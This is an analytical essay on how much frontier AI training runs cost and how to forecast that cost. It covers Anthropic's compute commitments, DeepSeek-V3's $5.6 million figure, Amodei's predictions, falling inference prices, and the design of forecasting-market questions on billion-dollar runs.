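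The same $60 billion would bring a $100 billion run forward by about three weeks, and even $500 billion of outside money would bring it forward by less than eight months. Investors can therefore speed up the first $10 billion run considerably, but at these shares a $100 billion run depends almost entirely on revenue, unless a government or a very rich parent company pays for it.

### The cost of being a year early

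The calculation treats revenue as known in advance, but a developer has to order computing one or two years before it learns what customers will pay, as Dario Amodei explained to Dwarkesh Patel in February 2026. In his example, as reported by Fortune, Anthropic's revenue was about $10 billion a year and had been growing tenfold annually. Two more years of that growth would bring it to $1 trillion, which in theory would justify ordering a similar amount of computing.

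If revenue grew only fivefold a year, it would reach $250 billion, and if the tenfold growth came a year late, it would be $100 billion. Either way, the company would owe $1 trillion for the year. Amodei said a company that had bought that much computing would go bankrupt even with revenue of $800 billion. He was fairly confident that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses" could arrive within one or two years. He thought the revenue might take up to five more years to follow, though he doubted it would take that long. He preferred to risk having too little computing for his customers, and accused unnamed rivals of "YOLOing" without understanding the danger.

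The example leaves out the option of renting excess computing capacity to another company, which is possible as long as chips are scarce. But if AI revenue fell short of expectations across the industry, other developers would be trying to rent out their capacity too.

By November, Anthropic had agreed to buy nearly the trillion dollars of computing that Amodei had ruled out, but over many more years. The press gave several totals for these commitments, which measure different things. One total, $518 billion, came from a confidential version of the prospectus seen by Reuters. KSL's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout* describes it as the least Anthropic expected to spend with six partners over a decade, largely under deals it couldn't cancel. Forlini used the public prospectus to reach $542 billion to $567 billion, adding $417 billion for capacity that starts in 2026 or 2027 and $125 billion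 to $150 billion for capacity that starts between 2028 and 2031.

Forlini also lists up to $120.5 billion of computing from SpaceX and $125.2 billion of lease payments for Anthropic Direct, a plan for partners to build data centres that Anthropic leases for five years. Adding those to Forlini's range gives $788 billion to $813 billion, which may be the source of the figure of about $800 billion that also circulated. If the first total already included some of the SpaceX capacity, that sum counts it twice.

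The amended prospectuses give higher totals. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026) notes that $213.8 billion of the $895.4 billion is conditional or can be terminated, leaving about $682 billion that is firmer. A week later the total was $900.9 billion in purchases and leases, which run to 2045 and are mostly for computing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). This is the best figure for everything Anthropic has signed.

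The payment schedule is a better guide than the total to whether Anthropic can pay. The company owes $70.7 billion in the twelve months from October 2026, slightly more than a year's revenue at the third-quarter rate. It expects to incur $451.6 billion in costs by the end of 2030. If that includes the first year's payments, the rest averages $117 billion a year, and keeping computing at 57% of revenue would require annual sales of about $200 billion, three times the third-quarter rate. Anthropic would reach that level in less than a year if revenue kept growing at its 2026 pace.

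Anthropic's customers can leave at any time, as Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. But Anthropic owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft at least $276.2 billion whether or not it uses the capacity, according to Sean (2026) in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*. The payments fall due only as the suppliers deliver, so if a data centre is late, Anthropic pays for it later. Anthropic also has a financial cushion. It made its first operating profit in the second quarter, and according to Williams, only two companies outside banking held more cash at the end of June.

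### Other people's balance sheets

Because Anthropic rents, much of the financial strain falls on the companies that build for it. Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026) reports that by the end of June Anthropic had signed $321.4 billion of leases that hadn't started yet. Its landlords can borrow against its promise to pay, and some of its suppliers are helping with the financing. Broadcom may provide up to $42 billion, Google $20 billion and Amazon $15 billion. Google and Amazon also invest in Anthropic, compete with it and buy from it, so a fall in its revenue would hurt them in several ways.

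The builders' own cash is running short. In July, *德银2026“WOW图表”来了* (张, 2026) reported that, according to Deutsche Bank, the largest cloud companies' capital spending had overtaken the cash from their operations. The Next Web reported in October that Alphabet and Meta had negative free cash flow, meaning they invested more than their businesses brought in. Both can borrow or draw on savings for years, so the shortfall does not yet cap their spending. But companies that used to pay for data centres out of profits now have to persuade lenders as well.

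Smaller cloud companies have less room to spend. In its outlook for 2027, Deutsche Bank noted that many of them carry heavy debt and depend on a few large customers and chip suppliers. 金融界's *AI撑增长、风险暗中发酵！德意志银行：2027年全球增速小幅升至3.5%* (2026) reports that the bank also doubted whether all the demand for computing came from end users, and warned that investment could fall if revenue arrived too late. An index of American chip stocks fell 17% in the week of 20 November, and Nvidia's shares had lost 34% since the start of the quarter.

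Even so, the bank's central forecast is that growth in equipment investment, led by the big American cloud companies, will slow from 16% at the end of 2026 to about 10% in 2027, according to 葛 (2026), in *德银全球展望*. The bank regarded the November sell-off as volatility that left the fundamentals intact.

### Delays that money doesn't remove

A developer with unlimited credit would still have to wait for buildings, power plants and chips. In 2025 Epoch AI argued that these lead times would slow the growth of computing, because investors want to see what one expansion earns before they pay for a much larger one, and they have to wait longer when the expansion is bigger.

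| Investment in computing | What the developer needs | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Rented chips | Almost none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Its own chips | About 6 months |
| $3 billion | A new data centre | 1 to 2 years |
| $10 billion to $30 billion | A very large data centre or power plant | 2 to 3 years |
| $30 billion | A major upgrade to a chip factory | 2 years |
| $300 billion | A new advanced chip factory | 4 to 5 years |

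On average, the lead time grows by about a year for each tenfold increase in computing. OpenAI then had more than $15 billion worth of computing, growing 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, it would have had a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030. Epoch AI's adjustment moves that to about 2035. Going from $15 billion to $1 trillion takes less than two tenfold increases, so most of the five-year delay comes from assuming that the lead times add up from one stage to the next. The size of the effect is also uncertain. The essay puts the increase at a year in one place and eight months in another, and acknowledges that it could be four.

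The argument applies to a company's total computing capacity. Epoch AI thought training runs could keep growing fivefold a year for another year or two if developers devoted a larger share of that capacity to them. Building faster, as xAI did with Colossus 1, or starting on permits before the money was in place would weaken the effect.

Little of the predicted slowdown had appeared by late 2026. OpenAI planned to triple its spending on computing that year, and sites of about a gigawatt were coming online sooner than the essay assumed. The essay expected Meta's Hyperion to reach 1.5 gigawatts in late 2029 or 2030, but Epoch AI later projected that it would have 1.6 gigawatts of computing power in 2028. Developers have also waited less than the argument assumes. Anthropic signed contracts for hundreds of billions of dollars before seeing what its existing computing would earn.

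The delays look real for much larger projects. The ten-gigawatt campus in Ohio has OpenAI as a customer and funding from SoftBank, yet construction will continue through 2032.

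## DeepSeek-V3's $5.6 million and the forecasts of rising cost

In January 2025, many investors suddenly doubted that AI developers would keep wanting enough computing to justify ten-gigawatt campuses. The Chinese developer DeepSeek had trained a model close to the best American ones and put the cost of the run at $5.576 million. That figure is credible for one final training run at rental rates, which is all it covers. But it was weak evidence against forecasts of billion-dollar runs, because those forecasts were about the most expensive model of its time, and DeepSeek had matched abilities that other companies' models already had.

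### How DeepSeek arrived at $5.576 million

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) calculates the $5.6 million cost by multiplying the GPU hours used by $2. This is the assumed hourly rental price of an H800, the version of Nvidia's H100 made for the Chinese market.

| Stage | Chip-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training on 14.8 trillion tokens | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Training on longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
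| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

The cluster had 2,048 chips, and each trillion tokens kept it busy for 3.7 days, so pre-training took a little under eight weeks.

The chip-hours are consistent with the model's size. DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token, so at the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, pre-training took about 3.3e24 FLOP. To finish in 2.664 million chip-hours, the chips had to average about 35% of the H100's peak speed, which is typical for a large run. The $5.6 million figure does depend on the rental price. At the $2.74 an hour that H100s rented for in October 2026, the same work would cost $7.6 million.

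GPT-4 cost $78 million to train at rental prices, the right basis for comparison, or fourteen times as much as DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek stated that its total excludes "prior research and ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms, or data" (an ablation is a trial that removes one feature to see what it contributes). The total also omits staff pay and the purchase price of the cluster. At Nesov's $40,000 per chip, including a share of the data centre, 2,048 chips would cost about $82 million. DeepSeek also used a model from its R1 series to train V3 to reason, and the table doesn't include the cost of training that model.

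Several design choices kept the chip-hours down:

- Each token passes through only 37 billion of the model's 671 billion parameters, an arrangement called a mixture of experts.
- Small adjustments to the routing spread tokens evenly among the experts, with less harm to quality than the usual penalty.
- Much of the arithmetic uses eight-bit numbers, which are coarser but faster and take less memory.
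- A schedule called DualPipe lets chips exchange data while they calculate, so they wait less.
- Custom code speeds up the traffic between servers.
- Savings in memory let DeepSeek avoid tensor parallelism, a costly way of splitting each calculation across chips.

DeepSeek also never had to return to an earlier copy of the model and repeat part of the run.

### Nvidia's 17% fall

V3 had been out for about a month before the stock market reacted. On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on V3, and on 27 January Nvidia's shares fell 17% in a day. Deutsche Bank's *AI deep research* (2025) attributed the fall to a "mistaken belief" that AI no longer needed the latest chips. The bank also said the January model had taken two months to train and cost less than $6 million, but those figures were for V3.

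Cheap training would hurt Nvidia only if developers trained the same models as before and kept the savings. The rise in H100 rents in autumn 2026 suggests that Deutsche Bank was right to reject the belief that cheap training would hurt Nvidia.

### Amodei's reply

In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, published that same January, Amodei argued that DeepSeek's results were roughly in line with the existing trend. In his invented example of scaling, a $1 million model solves 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40% and a $100 million model 60%. An innovation that doubles efficiency lets a developer reach 40% for $5 million. But better models are worth so much that the developer usually spends the original $10 million anyway and gets a better model. Savings therefore lead companies to spend more on training.

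In 2020, Dario Amodei's team estimated that better algorithms cut the cost of a given result by a factor of about 1.68 a year. In his 2025 essay, he guessed that the factor was about four a year with hardware and engineering included. He wrote that Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet 9 to 12 months earlier for "a few $10M's". On that trend, an equally good model would now be three to four times cheaper to train. He also judged V3 to be worse than Sonnet by a factor of two, so a training run costing an eighth as much as Sonnet's would have been normal.

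V3's $5.6 million would be an eighth of Sonnet's cost if Sonnet cost $45 million. If "a few" tens of millions means $20 million to $40 million, V3 was four to seven times cheaper, which is on the trend or slightly behind it. Without the factor of two, which was Amodei's own judgement, V3 was somewhat ahead of the trend, but still not a break with the past.

Amodei ran a competitor of DeepSeek and was writing to defend limits on chip exports to China, so an independent check of his figure is useful. V3 cost a fourteenth as much as GPT-4 and finished training about 28 months later, which means that cost fell by a factor of 3.1 a year. V3 was also the better model, so the cost of equal quality must have fallen faster, and his guess of a factor of four looks reasonable.

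He accepted the $6 million figure, though he noted that outsiders can verify the model's size but not how much text it was trained on. He objected to comparing it with the "billions" that American companies spend in total. DeepSeek reportedly had 50,000 chips of the H100's generation, worth about $1 billion. He guessed that this was within a factor of two or three of what the major American companies had. If the report was right, V3's run used 4% of the chips and less than 1% of the chip-hours available in a year, and the rest presumably went to experiments, other models and customers.

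### Scoring his forecast for 2026 and 2027

Amodei wrote that building AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things would take millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars, and would most likely happen in 2026 or 2027. He also wrote that several American companies would "definitely" have the chips by then. His forecast of when the technology would arrive cannot be called wrong before the end of 2027.

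The dollar figure in this forecast refers to the price of the hardware, since he described the chips themselves as costing tens of billions. On that reading he was right, because by November 2026 five American companies each owned a site worth tens of billions. The largest site had about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, and companies with several sites have more in total, so his figure of "millions" of chips has been met or nearly met. But the prediction needed little foresight, because OpenAI and its partners announced the $500 billion Stargate plan in the same month he made it.

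If the forecast refers to the cost of a single run, it has been much too high so far. A $20 billion run would cost forty times as much as Grok 4's training run, which has the highest published cost estimate.

He also expected American and Chinese developers to soon use DeepSeek's methods in "multi-billion dollar models". The forecast is plausible for American companies only if a model's cost includes experiments and staff. It looks wrong for China, at least among companies that have disclosed figures, since MiniMax and Z.ai each spent less than $220 million on R&D compute in a year.

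### R1, V4 and the spending that followed

In September 2025, *Nature* published DeepSeek's paper on R1, which gave a training cost of $294,000. ITPro, which had earlier reported Amodei's forecast of $100 billion models, wrote in *DeepSeek's R1 model training costs pour cold water* that the new figure appeared to have "completely shot down" his claims.

The $294,000 covers only the reinforcement learning that turned V3 into R1, and some data preparation. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that DeepSeek ran 512 H800s for about 198 hours to make an earlier version, R1-Zero, and for about 80 hours to make R1 itself. Preparing data took another 5,000 chip-hours. The total is about 147,000 chip-hours, again priced at $2 each, and excludes earlier experiments on older A100 chips. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* notes that the $294,000 is on top of roughly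 $6 million for the base model.

The figure supports Amodei's account. He had written in January that making R1 from V3 was probably very cheap, because reinforcement learning was so new that spending $1 million instead of $100,000 brought huge gains. He expected companies to quickly raise that spending to hundreds of millions and then billions of dollars.

DeepSeek disclosed less about V4, released in April 2026. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) gives the model's size and the amount of pre-training text, but not the chip-hours or cost of pre-training. The larger version, V4-Pro, uses 49 billion parameters per token and was trained on 33 trillion tokens, which implies 9.7e24 FLOP. At V3's cost per operation, that would cost about $16 million. The estimate excludes post-training, in which DeepSeek trained separate specialists in subjects such as mathematics and coding and merged them into one model.

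DeepSeek's training runs probably became more expensive too. A threefold rise in about 16 months works out to 2.2 times a year, close to the 2.4 that Cottier and colleagues found for frontier models. DeepSeek seems to have spent its savings from efficiency on training better models, as Amodei said developers do.

At the same $2 per chip-hour, training cost 88 times as much for Grok 4 as for V3. Grok 4 was a frontier model released six months after the sell-off. Anthropic's computing expense nearly quadrupled between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes, and investment across the industry also rose steeply. Some of this money was already under contract in January 2025, so cheaper training did not necessarily cause the increase, but the expectation that cheaper training would reduce spending was wrong.

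### How fast a known ability gets cheaper

*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that DeepSeek's next base model, which came about five months after V4-Pro, was comparable to it in knowledge, reasoning and coding. The new model uses at most 16 billion parameters per token and was trained on 45 trillion tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, that is about 4.3e24 FLOP, less than half of V4-Pro's total. The comparison of abilities rests on DeepSeek's own tests, and the compute estimate leaves out some of the work of processing long texts.

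Most other evidence concerns the price of using a model. In *The plunging price of thought*, an Epoch AI study, Roodman (2026) tracked the lowest cost of reaching given scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. Since 2023 that cost has fallen by about 47% a quarter, or a factor of 13 a year.

Roodman and Bye (2026) give an extreme example of falling prices in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for $0.0004 a question. Prices fall fastest when a level of performance is new, by a factor of 75 a year, and the decline slows to a factor of 4.7 a year after two years. They suggest that the first companies to reach a level can charge a premium until competitors catch up.

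Other researchers have measured slower declines.

| Source | What became cheaper | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei's guess, January 2025 | Training a model of fixed ability | About 4 times |
| Roodman | Cheapest way to reach a benchmark score | 13 times |
| Gundlach and colleagues | A given level of benchmark performance | 5 to 10 times |
| Zhu | AI services, adjusted for quality | 2.1 times |
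| Zhu | A completed task | No longer falling |

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) used data on the cost of running benchmarks. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) built a price index from 3,208 models and 86 providers, which covers much more of the market than the cheapest model at each score. Zhu found that the price of a completed task stopped falling because reasoning models used more tokens, which offset the lower price per token. Dropping benchmarks whose questions may have leaked into training data also changed the index by 0.49 log points a year, a factor of 1.6. A rate of thirteenfold a year is therefore probably too fast for AI services in general, though it may be right for exam-style questions.

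None of these price measurements shows how fast training costs fall. Amodei argued that improvements in training usually make models cheaper to run, but a developer can spend more on training to get a small model that is cheap to use. V4.1-Flash, for example, was trained on a third more text than V4-Pro. Prices also depend on profit margins. Nils Lehr, a reader of Roodman and Bye's summary, suggested that some of the price decline may come from companies selling at a loss.

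### Matching an ability and reaching a new one

The cost of reaching a known level of ability can fall while the cost of training the most advanced model rises. This would happen if the cost of matching Grok 4 fell by a factor of four each year, as Amodei's guess implies, and the cost of the most expensive run grew 2.4-fold a year.

| | July 2025 | July 2026 | July 2027 | July 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
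| Training a model equal to Grok 4 | $490 million | $120 million | $31 million | $8 million |
| Most expensive run | $490 million | $1.2 billion | $2.8 billion | $6.8 billion |

By 2028 the second cost would be nearly 900 times the first. These are projections, and no published estimate had reached $1.2 billion by December 2026. But they show why a run as cheap as V3's would not be evidence against a forecast of the record cost.

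Running the newest models can be expensive too. Epoch AI notes that reinforcement learning makes harder tasks possible, but these often need much longer outputs, and developers can't spread the cost of generating them over more users as they can with the cost of training.

The leader's earlier spending can also lower a follower's costs. The follower can skip experiments that failed elsewhere, and it may train on the leader's outputs, a practice called distillation. Amodei took no position on reports that DeepSeek had distilled Western models.

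Developers keep spending more, but the spending may not be worthwhile. At the rate Roodman and Bye found, the price of a new level of performance falls by two thirds in the first quarter, so its developer has little time to earn back the cost of an expensive run. DeepSeek judged that V4-Pro was only three to six months behind the frontier. Fortune (2026) gives its price as $3.48 per million output tokens, compared with $30 at OpenAI and $25 at Anthropic.

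Customers have nevertheless kept paying the higher prices. Anthropic's revenue was still growing quickly in the third quarter of 2026, months after V4-Pro went on sale. Some customers may be paying for products such as Claude Code rather than for an underlying model that is a few months ahead, but revenue figures don't show how many.

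## Is the price of one run still worth forecasting?

The price of one run is still useful to forecast because outsiders can tell a $500 million run from a $10 billion one, and Amodei's boldest forecasts missed by about that much. Nobody can tell from public evidence whether a particular run cost $0.8 billion or $1.2 billion, since runs no longer have clear beginnings and ends and companies have stopped publishing the numbers outsiders need to price them. The figure may also matter little to a developer whose customers pay for products and whose research budget goes mostly on experiments.

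### Where a run begins and ends

DeepSeek-V3 and R1 are two products built on one pre-training run. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds* (2025) counts them as a single model because R1 is V3 with more post-training. Anthropic's Fable and Mythos also share an underlying model. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* raises the possibility that OpenAI made GPT-5.6 by further training the base model of GPT-5.5, in which case even the pre-training would be spread over two releases.

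Suppose a base model costs $700 million and its developer spends another $200 million on post-training for each of two releases. Each release costs $900 million including the base model, but the two together cost $1.1 billion, so whether the first billion-dollar run has happened depends on whether the second release is counted as a continuation of the first. The choice hardly mattered for DeepSeek, because R1 added only about 5% to the cost of V3. It matters more now that reinforcement learning takes a larger share of the computing.

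The end of a run is also hard to date. According to *GPT 6*, one analyst's reference page, OpenAI pre-trained GPT-6 Astra from about January to July 2026, paused reinforcement learning on 14 August, resumed it on 28 August and released the model on 3 September. If those dates are right, OpenAI was training the model six days before releasing it, and could have continued training afterwards to make the next version.

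The cost of a small model is also hard to define when a large model writes its training data. The figure could include the computing used to train the large model, but then the full cost of that training would be counted for every model that learned from its output. Leaving it out is more practical, but understates what a newcomer would have to spend to repeat the work from scratch.

Users of Manifold, a site where people bet play money on future events, ran into the same difficulty. In the market *End of pre-training era for language models*, they bet on whether a frontier model would use more FLOP for fine-tuning than for pre-training before 2026, and put the chance at 42%. The market's creator counted all reinforcement learning and synthetic data as fine-tuning, and planned to call the result ambiguous if developers began mixing these into pre-training.

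A convention for calculating a run's cost can resolve most of this ambiguity, and Epoch AI already has one for its database. The executives who made forecasts in 2023 and 2024 had no such convention in mind, but the choice of convention would seldom change the calculated cost by more than a factor of two or three.

### A better model from a smaller run

GPT-5 is the strongest case against using the cost of a training run as a sign of progress. OpenAI released it in August 2025, six months after GPT-4.5. GPT-5 was better at many useful tasks but probably took less compute to train, as Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) explains.

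Until 2024, developers typically spent about a hundred times as much computing on pre-training as on post-training. Then they found methods that made extra post-training at least as useful as extra pre-training. In Epoch AI's illustration, a developer could replace $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training with $20 million and $2 million, and get equally good results. The figures are only illustrative. (A footnote puts GPT-4.5's actual cost a little below Grok 4's $500 million.)

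Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time, the computing power for experiments and the post-training data to apply the new methods to GPT-4.5 itself while rivals were catching up. Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer in *Where have the really big AI models gone* that he believes OpenAI thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet, which would have been "a big disaster".

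The most expensive model to train was no longer the best one. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most state-of-the-art models used less than three times its training compute, while the compute used in the largest runs was growing fivefold a year. The price of the largest run was therefore a poor predictor of what AI could do.

Epoch AI expected the dip to be temporary. Post-training compute was growing by as much as tenfold every four months, and at that pace $2 million of post-training spending would become $200 million in eight months. After that, a developer could keep scaling up post-training only by making the whole run bigger. Epoch AI therefore predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5.

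The prediction has probably come true, although OpenAI hasn't published the figure that would confirm it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits the model to years of research and large investments in pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment. Outsiders have guessed at the training compute of other 2026 models. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt, quoted in *Over eight months of progress in two*, speculated that Anthropic trained Mythos with around 1e27 FLOP. A calculation in *My picture of the present in AI* gives a similar figure for Mythos and for Spud, which OpenAI was then developing.

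Epoch AI assumed that GPT-4.5 was trained on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. At 35% utilisation, that is roughly 1e26 to 5e26 FLOP, so the guesses for 2026 are at least twice as high. They also roughly match the compute GPT-5 would have needed if OpenAI had kept making each generation a hundred times larger than the last.

Other computing has grown as well. OpenAI's R&D compute spending was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, even though its flagship's final training run shrank that year. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the monthly cost of the coding agents used by OpenAI's own researchers, at customer prices, has recently about doubled each month. The price of a run includes none of this, even when the agents' work improves the next model. The objection therefore holds for forecasts of ability, but for forecasts of spending it means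 only that the run is one part of the total.

### Pricing a run without the inputs

Developers still occasionally disclose figures for individual models. In March 2025 the programmer Simon Willison (2025) recorded a statement from Anthropic that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars and was not a 1e26 FLOP model, though future models would be much bigger. Most announcements in 2026 don't give both a cost and a size for a named model.

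Without such statements, the estimates are very loose. At $2 per chip-hour, the ranges for GPT-4.5's chip count and training time imply a cost of anywhere from about $170 million to $790 million. Epoch AI grades its training-compute figures as accurate to within a factor of 3 ("Confident"), 10 ("Likely") or 30 ("Speculative"). If a "Speculative" estimate is 1e27 FLOP, the true figure could be anywhere from about 3e25 to 3e28.

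Epoch AI estimated the training compute of some closed models, including Claude 3 Opus, from their benchmark scores. This is reasonable if nothing better exists, but GPT-5 shows that a model with unusually good post-training would look as if it had taken a much larger run.

The Mythos guess assumes that Anthropic used about 300 megawatts of its computing for three months, equivalent to 200,000 H100s at 40% utilisation. This gives 1.3e27 FLOP. Renting that many H100s for three months would cost about $0.9 billion at $2 an hour each, or $1.2 billion at the October 2026 price of $2.74.

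Anthropic's own computing bill implies a lower cost. The company spent about $3 billion on computing in the last quarter of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) uses an OpenAI memo to investors that put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts at the end of that year. A run using 300 megawatts would take a fifth of that capacity, or about $0.6 billion of the quarter's bill. The gap is plausible, since many of Anthropic's chips are Amazon's and Google's, which are cheaper than Nvidia's. But the 300 megawatts is an assumption, and a somewhat larger share would push even the lower figure above $1 billion.

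### What the forecasting sites asked

Manifold users began arguing about billion-dollar runs almost as soon as Amodei predicted them. Traders in the market *How many billion dollar AI training runs will occur in 2024* gave a 73% chance that there would be none, a better forecast than Amodei's expectation of several. The market's creator allowed staff pay and data to count towards the cost, and commenters immediately asked whether experiments counted too.

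Whether GPT-4.5 counts as a billion-dollar training run depends on which costs are included. Its final run cost about $400 million, but adding experiments and staff in the proportions that Cottier and colleagues found brings the total to between $1.2 billion and $1.7 billion. Another commenter imagined OpenAI spending $1 billion on a failed attempt, fixing the errors and restarting, and asked whether that would count as one run or two. A third suggested counting laboratories that spend over $1 billion a year instead, then found that Google's accounts don't report that spending separately.

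Metaculus, where people submit probabilities rather than bets, opened *What will the most expensive AI training run be* in June 2023, and 25 forecasters estimated the cost for a series of years. The first result was $178 million, and the community did well with a median forecast of $128 million. But $178 million matches none of the usual figures. In Epoch AI's amortised series, the record was $40 million to $50 million until Grok 4 raised it to $500 million, and GPT-4 cost $78 million at rental prices.

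The median forecasts for later years on Metaculus are $379 million, $873 million and about $1 billion, where the scale seems to end. A forecaster who expects a $5 billion run has no way to distinguish it from a $1.1 billion run.

FLOP questions avoid the argument about prices, but somebody still has to announce the answer. Metaculus' *Will the US government deem that an AI model has been trained* (2024) concerned runs of at least 1e26 FLOP before 2026, and the community put the chance at 90%. Metaculus annulled the question on 20 January 2025, probably because President Trump revoked the executive order that required developers to report such runs that day. A month later xAI released Grok 3, the first model that Epoch AI estimates to have passed 1e26 FLOP.

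The best-specified example is RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025), a forecasting question about whether a training run will reach 1e27 FLOP before June 2027. It resolves on the developer's statements, then on Epoch AI's estimates, or on expert advice if Epoch AI stops publishing. Epoch AI's estimates count whatever their confidence grade, even "Speculative". With these rules, forecasters at least know in advance which number will count, though accepting such uncertain figures sounds careless. If the guesses about Mythos are right, a run of this size has already happened, and forecasters are now predicting whether anyone will publish its compute figure.

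### Could anyone settle the billion-dollar question today?

The Manifold market *Will any frontier-class model training run be announced with >$1B total compute* closes on 31 December 2026 and stands at 55%, though almost nobody has traded on it. The creator accepts as evidence a disclosure by the developer, a calculation by Epoch AI from a disclosed FLOP count and market prices, or a credible academic estimate.

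No developer has made such a disclosure, and Epoch AI's highest published cost is $490 million at rental prices, for Grok 4. On that evidence the answer is no, but the case for yes is stronger than those figures suggest. Pricing Grok 4's 5e26 FLOP at 35% utilisation and $2.74 an hour gives $1.1 billion, and a trader who wanted a yes could fairly call that a calculation from FLOP and market prices. The only obstacle is that Epoch AI calculated the cost differently.

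The rules also accept published estimates of what a model cost "at face value if from credible sources". Jeetu Patel, the president of Cisco, gave an estimate of $3 billion to $5 billion, but he may not be a credible source on training costs. His remark was also vague, and counting it would settle the question with the least informative figure available.

A question about what the companies actually spent can't be answered from the public record, so it is better to ask about the record itself. One item in Manifold's *What will happen in 2026 related to AI* does this well. It is about whether Epoch AI "will estimate" a run of more than 5e27 FLOP, which the creator can check in a few minutes.

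### Reasons to keep counting dollars

Computing gets cheaper every year, so growth in FLOP overstates the growth in developers' effort. From GPT-4 to Grok 4, the compute used in the largest known run grew about 25-fold, but its amortised cost grew only about twelvefold. Epoch AI argued in 2023 that dollar cost was a better guide than FLOP to a run's real economic expense, how much developers were willing to spend, and who could afford to take part.

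The cost of a run also shows how much a company is betting on one recipe, which a yearly budget doesn't. A developer can stop after any of its many small experiments, but a final run ties up a large block of chips for months. If that run disappoints, as GPT-4.5 apparently did, most of the money is gone.

The old forecasts were about the price of a run. Someone who compared Cotra's $1 billion for 2025 with a company's R&D budget would call it far too low, when it was too high by a factor of two. A change of units doesn't cause this problem if the quantity stays the same. Metaculus' *What will be the maximum compute (in petaFLOPS-days) ever used* (2021) uses a unit that is now rare, but its forecasts are still easy to score because Grok 4's 5e26 FLOP converts to 5.8 million petaFLOPS-days. There is no similar conversion from the price of a run to a company's budget or the price of a cluster.

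### Four other measures

| Measure | What it covers | Who publishes it | How it misleads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training FLOP | Arithmetic in one model's training | A few developers, and outside researchers | Ignores price, and treats inefficient and efficient training alike |
| Yearly R&D compute | All computing used to make models | A few listed companies, and outside researchers | Hides the size of any one run, and is hard to separate from serving customers |
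| Cluster power | Capacity of a site | Owners, permit offices, and researchers with satellite images | Says nothing about use, and a megawatt of new chips does more work than a megawatt of old ones |
| Compute commitments | Future purchases and leases | Companies, in stock market filings | Mixes many years and uses, and some contracts are conditional |

One advantage of forecasting training FLOP is that laws use it. *Explaining frontier model* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the European Union sets a threshold at 1e25 FLOP and that California and New York set one at 1e26. Developers near those thresholds have to calculate their totals, even if they don't publish them. But a fixed threshold soon stops marking the frontier. In 2025 Epoch AI projected about 30 notable models above 1e26 by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

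Power is easier to observe, and for OpenAI it gives about the same estimate of computing capacity as spending does. The company disclosed 0.2 gigawatts of computing at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and an estimated 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converted the last figure into 1.74 million H100-equivalents, and got 1.64 million from OpenAI's cloud bills. The two methods agree much less well for Anthropic, which had about three quarters of OpenAI's power at the end of 2025 but had spent only 42% as much on cloud computing that year. That gap, which is visible only with both figures, could be due to rapid growth late in the year, cheaper chips or different accounting.

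Spending commitments are the largest figures but the least useful for this purpose. About half of Anthropic's total commitments fall in 2031 or later, according to figures in *Anthropic's spending exposes AI's profit problem* (Rubio-Licht, 2026). Figures for past spending are much firmer. Anthropic spent $433 million on computing in 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

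For new forecasts, yearly R&D compute is probably the best of the four measures. It includes the experiments and the agents, and it doesn't depend on where a run ends. But Anthropic's filing gives only a combined total for research and customers, so until the large developers publish the split, a forecast of total computing expense will be easier to score.

### A draft question

A question about one run can still work if it sets the rules in advance and allows for missing evidence. This is one version:

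*Will any AI model whose training ended in 2027 have cost at least $1 billion to train, at rental prices?*

- The cost covers chip time for pre-training and for all post-training up to the model's first release to customers. It leaves out experiments, abandoned attempts, staff, data and the training of any other model that supplied text.
- If several releases share a base model, only the most expensive release counts, with the full cost of its base.
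- The price per chip-hour is the rent the developer paid. If nobody knows it, or the developer owns the chips, the price is the average rent in actual deals for the same or the most similar chip during the run.
- A filing or technical report in which the developer gives the cost or the chip-hours takes precedence. Epoch AI's central estimate comes next, whatever its confidence grade. Remarks that don't define the cost don't count.
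- The answer is yes if any such figure reaches $1 billion by the end of 2028. It is no only if there are lower figures for the largest 2027 model from at least four of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX. Otherwise the organisers annul the question.

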